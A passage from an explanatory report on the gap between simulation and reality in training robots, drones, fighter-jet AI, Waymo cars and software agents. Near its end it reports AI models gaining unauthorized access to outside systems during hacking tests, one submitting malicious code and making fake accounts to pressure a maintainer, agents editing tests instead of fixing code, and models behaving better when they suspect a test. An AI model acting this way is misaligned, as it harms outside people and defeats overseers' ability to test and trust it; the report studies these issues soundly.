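Suppose instead that a fallen robot has a 10% chance of getting up at each step. The loss drops from 33 points to about 4. The same calculation for other sizes of error, always out of a possible 100, gives:

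| Next-state error | Usual bound | Exact worst case | Loss if the robot can get up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 | 18.5 |

The worst case is roughly right for irreversible errors but much too pessimistic for tasks in which a robot can recover from its mistakes. This is probably one reason robots learn to walk in simulation far more reliably than one would guess from the lemma.

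The lemma also uses the simulator's largest error, even if that error occurs in a situation the robot never meets. A proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the errors only along the path the policy takes, which usually gives a smaller total. But training pulls the policy toward situations that the simulator overrates, so engineers can't assume the policy will stay where the simulator is accurate.

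The lemma is also too optimistic in one respect. It compares a single policy's performance in simulation and in reality, while an engineer wants to know how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall can be twice as large as the gap for a single policy, because the simulator may overestimate the trained policy and underestimate the best one.

### Narrowing the gap

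Engineers usually begin by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. They weigh its parts, time its motors and record how it responds to commands. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes measuring how much turning force a robot hand's motor produces for a given electric current. These measurements go out of date, though, because batteries age, gears wear, and a knock can shift a camera by a degree or two.

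In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They made the images deliberately unrealistic, with random lighting and random, often garish textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, because its training images varied so much that real ones were just another variation. Roboticists call this domain randomization, and the delivery robot's training on thousands of varied staircases applied the same idea to physics. The drawback is that a robot trained on every surface from ice to rubber may be too cautious, walking on rubber as though it were ice.

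Another method uses information that is available in the simulator but not to a real robot. The delivery robot can't see how slippery a step is, but the simulator contains the exact value. Engineers first train a "teacher" policy that receives this value and the exact shape of the stairs, which makes the task much easier to learn. They then train a "student" policy that receives only simulated readings from the robot's own sensors, and reward it for choosing the same actions as the teacher. The student must therefore estimate the friction from indirect signs, such as how far its foot slid on the last few steps. Engineers install only the student on the real robot. Takahiro Miki and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way, and in 2022 they reported that it had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

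The remaining remedy is to correct the simulator with a little real experience. The robot tries the task in the real world, and engineers record where the simulator's predictions were wrong. They train a statistical model to predict these errors, add it to the simulator, and continue training the robot there.

These methods work well together. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of research on two-legged robots, recommends matching the simulator to the robot, randomizing what remains uncertain, and letting the robot adapt as it operates.

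### Fifty seconds of flight

The racing drone Swift shows how much a small amount of real data can help. In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera and steer through a series of gates, reaching speeds of more than 100 kilometers an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift's policy was trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

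The policy then flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system (cameras around the hall) tracked the drone's exact position. These flights showed that motion blur made the drone's estimate of its position drift, and that the forces on the drone differed from the simulated ones. The researchers modeled both errors and trained the policy for another 20 million simulated steps. When they repeated the process with new flights, lap times changed by only about 0.02 seconds.

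Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four of the other ten races after hitting the opponent, four after hitting a gate, and two because it was slower.

To find out how much the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other controllers in a more realistic simulator. Neither an uncorrected policy nor one trained with domain randomization could complete a lap. The test favored Swift because the simulator's sensor errors came from the same recordings as Swift's corrections. The researchers acknowledged this and ran another comparison in which every controller could use the recorded sensor errors. The others improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

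The 50-second figure leaves out data from other real flights on the same track. The researchers used those flights to measure aerodynamic forces, which required the motion-capture system. The human pilots had a week to practice on the track, so the extra data was hardly an unfair advantage, but it does mean that Swift was prepared for only one track under one set of conditions. A change in the lighting could make it fail. The human pilots could also keep racing after a crash, which Swift had never trained to do.

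### The 2025 Abu Dhabi race

The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled out that kind of preparation by supplying the drones, banning motion capture, and not letting teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology, which relied mainly on randomization. During training, the team varied most of the drone's physical properties by 30% to 50%, and the resulting controller flew the real drone with no further training. The separate network that found the gates in camera images did need real data, and the team trained it on seven synthetic images for every real one.

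MonoRace won the time trial for AI teams and then a knockout tournament against three human champions. Its official times in the first two rounds were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14. None of the three humans has a recorded finishing time in the heats against MonoRace, and MonoRace has none in the final. It was clearly faster than the humans, but it was also vulnerable to the kinds of mishaps that stopped them.

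The drone's real finishing times closely matched the simulated averages, but the simulator was much worse at predicting crashes because it did not accurately reproduce the errors the drone made in working out its position from camera images. The crash rate matters more than the lap time when deciding whether to trust a machine near people.

The team found some of the causes through crashes. The controller that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. It crashed on the other two because hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The engineers then had the drone use predicted accelerations whenever this happened, and it finished all three remaining flights. This was ordinary trial and error, acceptable because the drone weighed less than a kilogram and flew in a hall built for racing.

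### An AI pilot with a human in the cockpit

Engineers can't learn from crashes in this way with a fighter jet. The US military research agency DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution program in simulation, where the best AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020. In December 2022, several AI pilots from the program flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments, with a safety pilot aboard. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. The agency had planned to test the AI in smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved a year or more.

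The team then worked up gradually to dogfights against a human-flown F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how they started with defensive maneuvers and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so they were evidently still learning a good deal from real flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight.

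That is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. Even if none of the 21 flights needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight. There is less evidence about skill, because officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet*, 2024).

The flights have since become more demanding. In April 2026, AI agents used a real infrared sensor on the X-62A to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a converted F-16 from the standard fleet. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. Simulation has replaced much of the AI's early flying, but after more than three years of flights the program still relies on live supervision.

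### Robots that walk

Training in simulation has worked best for walking. *Closing the Reality Gap* credits it for the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, and according to the review of two-legged robots, most current systems are trained in simulation before they run on hardware. Training can also be very quick, as the title of *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) indicates.

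Simulated robots still differ measurably from real ones. *BFM-Zero* (2025) measures how closely a humanoid followed six set motions, including slow walking, marching and dancing. Its average error was about 40% larger in reality than in a simulator with randomized physics, but the difference was only 0.0117 radians per joint, or about two-thirds of a degree.

Walking can tolerate an error like that because the robot corrects itself at every step. If a foot lands a centimeter too far forward, the next step can make up for it. The floor is also firm and doesn't move. The last column of the table above covers these conditions, where errors happen at the same rate but rarely last.

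### Robots that handle objects

A robot's hand has much less room for error than its foot. If a fingertip is two millimeters too high, it may miss the edge of a cup or knock the cup over. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the simulation lemma for systems in which small differences have small effects. The lemma requires that a difference between the simulated and real states not grow much from one step to the next, with a limit of about 1% per step when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Contact can easily break this condition, since a tiny difference in position decides whether the finger touches the cup at all.

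Results from 2026 vary widely. *DexSim2Real* (2026), which is toward the upper end, reports an average success rate of 78.2% on six real tasks without any real demonstrations, using a large pretrained AI model to guide the randomization. On stacking, success fell from 93.1% in simulation to 85.7% on the real robot. With ordinary randomization, it fell from 88.5% to 58.3%. An engineer who saw only the simulated scores would have badly underestimated the difference between the two methods, which was 4.6 percentage points in simulation and 27.4 on the real robot.

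*AffordSim* (2026) is at the other end, with the best of its five simulation-trained policies succeeding in a quarter of its attempts with a real arm. It succeeded in up to 40% of attempts at placing objects, 30% at pouring, and 10% at hanging a mug on a rack. These failures may be weak evidence of poor transfer, however, because the same tasks were also the hardest in simulation, and a robot can't transfer a skill it hasn't learned. Success rates in different papers also aren't directly comparable, since each team chose its own tasks.

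Adding a little real practice to simulated training often helps a great deal. *DEXTERA* (2026) tested three kinds of policy on six combinations of task and robot. Policies trained only in simulation succeeded in 16% to 37% of real attempts on average. Adding a limited number of real demonstrations to the training raised the averages to between 56% and 68%.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) makes a stronger case for replacing real demonstrations with simulated ones. A humanoid had to walk to a table and then handle an object. Training on 100 simulated demonstrations produced 43.3% success, about the same as training on 100 real ones. Both versions started from GR00T N1.7, a general robot model that Nvidia had already trained, so neither learned from scratch. There were also few trials. On one task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts after simulated training and 8 of 20 after real training. The 95% confidence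 interval for that difference runs from simulated training being about 35 percentage points worse to 25 points better, which is much too wide to show that the two are equally good.

Another approach is to train only part of the robot's behavior in simulation. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation decides where the robot should touch an object, and a planner continually recalculates how to move it. The robot pushed most objects to the right place every time, including ones it had never seen, and succeeded 88% of the time when it had to use its surroundings to help move an object. A single learned policy for the whole task succeeded in 35% of attempts, and the planner alone never succeeded.

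*Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports good transfer from simulation to a real flexible arm pulled into shape by tendons, although soft materials should be even harder to simulate because they bend in too many ways to calculate quickly. Its simulator treats the arm as a chain of stiff pieces. In simulation, the arm succeeded in 73% of attempts at grasping and at operating a switch. The real arm succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at grasping and 18 of 23 at operating the switch. Engineers can measure how an arm like this bends, since it is part of the robot. Shirts and bowel walls differ from one to the next, so this result is only weak evidence that robots could learn to handle them in simulation.

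### How Waymo trains its cars

A car's brakes and tires are fairly easy to simulate, but other people are harder because they react to what the car does. Mistakes on the road are also hard to undo. A Waymo executive stressed in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that software in the physical world has no refresh button. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and trains them with simulation, recorded driving and supervised road tests.

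The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) compares this to stepping into a video. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it continues as recorded. A policy trained on such replays could learn that other drivers never respond. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts, and considers this essential for reinforcement learning.

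Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main parts: a Driver, a Simulator that creates situations, and a Critic that judges how well the Driver handled them. All three build on the same foundation model, a large network trained for general use. An improvement in one part can therefore help the others, but all three could also share the same flaws. If the shared model misclassifies an unusual road sign, the Driver may ignore the sign and the Critic may not flag the error. The same problem arises when pilots train and take their final test in similar simulators.

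Recorded drives contain few examples of the rarest dangers, so Waymo (2026) introduced a program in February that generates whole driving scenes. The program builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, and produces both camera images and the distance measurements that lidar, a laser sensor, would record. Engineers can generate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road by describing it in words. They can also change a recorded drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car would have sensed.

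The model can produce things that no Waymo car has ever encountered, which addresses the weakness in randomization that the dog on the staircase illustrated. Somebody still has to think to ask for them, or find them by generating many scenes. It is also hard to check whether a generated scene is accurate. An elephant may look perfect but move as no real elephant would, and Waymo has few real encounters with elephants to compare it with. The company says simulations made from actual footage are the most realistic.

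Waymo's cars had driven billions of miles in simulation by February, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. The company introduces harder kinds of real-world driving in stages, and specialists sit behind the wheel before it carries the public. It tested its software on freeways for years before offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025.

### Waymo's record on city streets

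*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. In its September update, Waymo (2026) estimated that this amounted to 841 fewer crashes with injuries.

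These percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. If a reduction of 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,030 crashes with injuries and Waymo had about 185, enough for a firm comparison. For serious injuries, Waymo reports a reduction of 55 crashes, so humans would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. The difference is still large, but one or two more bad crashes would noticeably change the percentage. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so a comparison over this distance would be based on only about three expected deaths.

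Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles in its record come from versions no longer in use.

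The record also covers some places much better than others. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, according to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page.

### Construction zones on the freeway

In 2026, some of Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country in May. In June it issued a recall, which covered nearly 3,800 vehicles according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). It changed its software and began gradually bringing the rides back in late July.

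On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then paused freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

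A closed ramp is much more ordinary than a tornado or an elephant. Waymo knew about this problem from May onward and could simulate as many construction zones as it liked. Its changes presumably passed its own tests before the rides resumed, yet the cars kept making the same kind of mistake. Waymo hasn't said publicly what its tests missed. Real closures may vary more than the simulated ones, with cones out of line or a sign facing the wrong way. Or the software may have recognized the cones but not what the workers meant by them.

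According to Waymo, none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury, so it learned about a serious fault without harming anyone. That was partly luck, because no supervisor was in the car to stop it, and the road workers had not agreed to take part in a test. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Outside California, Waymo is still testing on freeways, with specialists behind the wheel again.

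## Software agents trained with simulated tools and users

A software agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It reads a web page or an error message and writes a command, which the tool carries out. Since everything it acts on is software, its practice can be much closer to reality than that of a robot climbing a simulated staircase, which only approximates a real one. The agent can practice on a copy of an accounting program that works just like the original.

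An agent that practiced on live systems might delete a company's records or send nonsense to its customers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, also mention the risk to private data and the difficulty of setting up the same real situation twice. Developers therefore train an agent in a practice environment, where they can undo whatever it breaks.

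### Learning from groups of attempts

Suppose the task is to refund a customer's order. The agent tries it several times from the same starting point. After each attempt, a checker looks at the database and gives a reward of 1 if the refund is right and 0 if it isn't. A common RL method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the others:

score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

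If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the agent learns nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks that the agent can do only some of the time, and a way to restart each task from exactly the same point. A live system rarely allows this because the first attempt has already had real effects, such as sending money to a customer.

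### Real code, replicas and predictions

For programming tasks, developers use a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer that runs real code. The agent changes a program, and automatic tests check whether the change works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes one project that built more than 45,000 sandboxes from over 10,000 collections of code. Another project damages a working system with destructive commands and has the agent repair it.

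Websites and business software often belong to someone else, so developers build replicas. In one set of more than 1,000 replicas, each runs on a real database, so a checker can verify exactly what the agent changed. Instead of building a replica, developers can have a second language model predict what the screen would show after each click. They can also simulate a customer by giving a language model a goal and having it write the customer's messages.

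These substitutes differ greatly in accuracy. A sandbox that runs the same program as production (the live system that customers use) can be a near-exact copy. In the terms of the simulation lemma, its next-state error is close to zero. The agent may still exploit a flaw in the checker, for instance by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. Production will also have more data, users and breakdowns, but engineers know about most of these differences and can add them to the sandbox. They can't copy a customer the way they copy a program, and a real customer may forget the order number, misread a question or lose patience.

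### An expense claim in practice and in the office

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the differences between simulation and reality into four parts: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world changes in response, and what earns a reward. An agent that pays employees' expense claims could go wrong in all four.

In the practice environment, every claim is written in tidy English and has a typed receipt, but at the office one arrives in Chinese with a crumpled receipt that the scanner misreads. The practice software has a single tool for paying claims, while the company's has three with similar names, one of which draws on the wrong account. Practice payments go through at once, but the real bank sometimes responds late, and an agent that mistakes the delay for a failure will pay the claim twice. The practice environment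 rewards the agent for each claim it pays correctly, while the company also cares about the bank's fee for urgent transfers and how long employees wait.

Liu and colleagues cite a study that measured the first of these. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of its tool calls with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones. For a Chinese model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the details in Chinese where the software accepted only English. The expense agent might enter the Chinese word for "travel" as the category, and the software would reject it. All five models in the study made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had probably seen far less Igbo, so better knowledge of a language doesn't necessarily close this gap.

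Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, a remedy roboticists use. Under this approach, the expense agent would practice with misspelled claims, decoy tools, random delays and hidden fees.

### Practice in a predicted environment

An agent might be able to practice without the real software if a language model can predict what that software would do. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* with a system called DreamGym. They trained a language model on recorded sessions to predict, in text, what the agent would see after each action and whether it had completed the task. The model also invents new tasks based on those the agent completes about half the time, which teach it the most.

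The researchers trained three small language models in DreamGym with each of two RL methods, then tested them in the original environments. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and WebArena-Lite uses replicas of websites. The table gives the average success rate over the six combinations of model and method.

| Environment | 80,000 steps in the original environment | Predicted environment only | Predicted environment, then 5,000 original steps |
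|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Agents that practiced only on predicted responses did almost as well on WebShop as agents that practiced for 80,000 steps in the original environment, and about 6 points worse on ALFWorld. After 5,000 added steps in the original environment, they did better than those agents on both. The added steps raised success rates by about 4 to 11 points on WebShop and 2 to 11 on ALFWorld, depending on the model and method.

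On WebArena-Lite it made almost no difference. DreamGym nearly doubled the success rate there, but the baseline was weak because the replica websites are hard to reset and agents rarely succeed on them, which leaves little to learn from. The paper's text gives DreamGym's success rate on WebArena as above 30%, but no agent in its results table exceeded 14.5%.

The "original" environments are also simulations (WebShop, for example, is a simulated online store), so the experiment measures transfer from one simulation to a more detailed one. DreamGym's predictions also came from recordings of earlier sessions in those environments, so even agents that never practiced there benefited from previous practice by others. The recordings seem more useful for building a simulator than for direct imitation, because agents that copied 20,000 recorded steps averaged only 33% on WebShop.

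Errors in the predictions add up over a long task. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the best models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in simple text worlds. At that rate, about a quarter of 30-step practice runs would contain an error. Accuracy also falls as the agent explores situations that the recordings didn't cover. A small error may spoil a run, since a predicted shop page can look almost perfect but leave out the one product the customer wants. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the facts in a database, so that a sold-out item stays sold out.

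Agents may occasionally learn better from predictions of an environment than from the environment itself. On OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, agents trained on predictions outperformed agents trained in the original environment. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictions gave more consistent feedback.

### 451 people in place of a simulated customer

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, a language model plays the customer. The agent has to change orders or flight bookings while following the company's rules, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. To find out how lifelike the simulated customers are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers using the test's own task descriptions. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, and the researchers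 ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The people and the simulators dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to people. The score is the average of six parts. Four compare behavior: the customer's style, how much information they give at once, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated the conversation. The researchers scored each behavior with this formula:

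similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (the sum of the two rates)

For example, 15.3% of the people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of the GPT-4o-based simulator's, which gives a similarity of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, so even a perfect simulator would be unlikely to score 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted to problems much as people did (87.6, against 93.5 between groups of people), but its style was very different from theirs (45.1, against 87.4). More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. GPT-5 scored 72.4, about the same as the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

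The simulated customers were too cooperative. A person might open by saying only that they need help with a return, while a simulator gives the name, email address, order number and date all at once. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

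This made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A company that relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail 22 of every 100 customers, but it would actually fail 36. An agent trained with such simulated customers would also get little practice at getting an order number from someone who is annoyed.

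It may not be easy to make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like the people in their study, and tested it on 50 tasks. Its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some of its behaviors became less like people's, although others became more like them.

The automatic reward also often differed from the customers' judgments. In 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those it scored as successes, the person thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The person's judgment can be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid. But an agent trained only on the automatic reward could learn to leave the database in the right state and still annoy many customers.

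The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were paid to play a role. Someone about to lose the price of a real flight is probably less patient, so the study may well understate the gap.

### The customers a simulator leaves out

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a related study with 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It first shows that an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

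In this study, simulated customers were easier for the agent than real ones on some tasks but not on others. On moderately difficult tasks, where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. The result on the hardest tasks may be partly luck, because an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The drop on the moderate tasks is harder to explain by luck.

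The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4% and 52.1%. The simulator was also a poorer guide to the Black speakers, so practicing only with simulated customers may help an agent least with the people it already serves worst.

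### Training with more difficult customers

If simulated customers are too similar and too polite, developers can vary them, much as roboticists vary the friction of a simulated staircase. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes instructions for simulated customers, compares the resulting conversations with those of real people, and revises the instructions. The resulting customers included a distracted commuter and a forgetful elderly person, and some were told not to give the order number in their first message. Human judges who read the conversations thought these customers were real people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for actual people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

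The researchers then trained two copies of an agent on successful conversations, one with standard customers only and the other with a mixture of standard and varied customers. Thirty-six people held 239 conversations with the agents without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its conversations, compared with 29.5% for the other. It took unwanted actions in 10.2%, compared with 18.6%.

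But the study is small. If each agent handled about half of the conversations, the confidence interval for the difference in success runs from about 5 points worse to 19 points better. The evidence on unwanted actions is a little stronger, although that interval also includes zero, barely. Both agents learned by imitating successful conversations, so the study doesn't show what RL with varied customers would achieve.

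### Live users and leaky test environments

Developers could avoid unrealistic simulated customers by training agents on real ones, as Silver and Sutton would like, but few seem to do so. Of the 22 training methods that Li, Wang and colleagues compare, only OpenClaw-RL learns from live users. A second model judges the agent's individual steps, and the agent also learns from what becomes clear later in the conversation. However, this approach exposes real people to every mistake the agent makes.

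Practice environments can also harm people if they aren't isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened in tests of hacking skill built by the same partner company. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

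The four cases occurred in tests, not training. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but an automated search can miss cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the four.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in an exercise where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge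 to accept it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It has since tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In both incidents, the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, so neither incident indicates how often ordinary practice goes wrong.

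### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a walking robot, a language model has read a great deal about tests and simulations, so it may recognize one and act differently. Even a perfect copy of a company's software could then give misleading results if a minor detail, such as an invented customer name, revealed that it was a simulation.

Suspicion alone does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, so the important question is how much its behavior changes.

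There is little evidence so far about whether agents behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and this one comes from a single environment.

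Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for the company's three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says very little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

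If an agent cheats less when it recognizes a practice environment, this could undermine training as well as testing. Its developers will see little cheating to discourage, so further practice might not change how it behaves with real customers. Once the agent is in use, developers can have a second model monitor its actions and reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

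A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Better labels on practice environments might not fix this, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence against a model, even if the model reasons that nothing there is real.

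## Learning from records alone

Learning from a record of real events avoids the inaccuracies of a simulation, such as customers who are more polite than real ones. But a record can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. How much that matters depends on what the learner wants from the record.

Suppose the delivery robot has a year of logs from a skilled human operator. In *imitation learning*, it learns to do what the operator did in each situation. The logs don't need to record how each descent turned out, because the method treats the operator's actions as correct. Offline RL also uses the results to search for a policy that would do better than the operator. Imitation is usually easier, but it rarely produces a robot better than the person it copies.

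### How small copying errors grow

If the robot copies the operator correctly 999 times out of 1,000, and a descent takes 200 decisions, it will make at least one mistake in about 18% of descents. The mistake may be trivial, such as placing a foot slightly too near the edge of a step. But the operator never put a foot there, so the logs contain no example of how to recover. The robot is more likely to make another mistake in an unfamiliar position, which leaves it in an even less familiar one.

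Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the expert met, and T is the number of steps, the extra cost is at most T²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square informally. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the robot is completely lost from then on, it gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. Averaged over every possible t, and provided that mistakes are rare, this comes to

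expected wrong steps ≈ εT²/2

The robot averages about 19 wrong steps per descent on the 200-step staircase and about 71 on a 400-step staircase, nearly four times as many. A robot that recovered immediately from each mistake would average only 0.2 on the shorter staircase and 0.4 on the longer one.

On most tasks, a robot does better than this bound, because after a mistake it often returns to a familiar situation. But on some tasks it does not, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no better bound holds for every task.

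### Corrections from the expert

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, trains the robot on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The robot first learns from the operator's logs. It then attempts the task while the operator notes what they would have done at each step. The engineers add these notes to the logs, retrain the robot on all the data so far, and repeat the process. The logs gradually come to include the awkward positions this robot gets into and how to recover from them.

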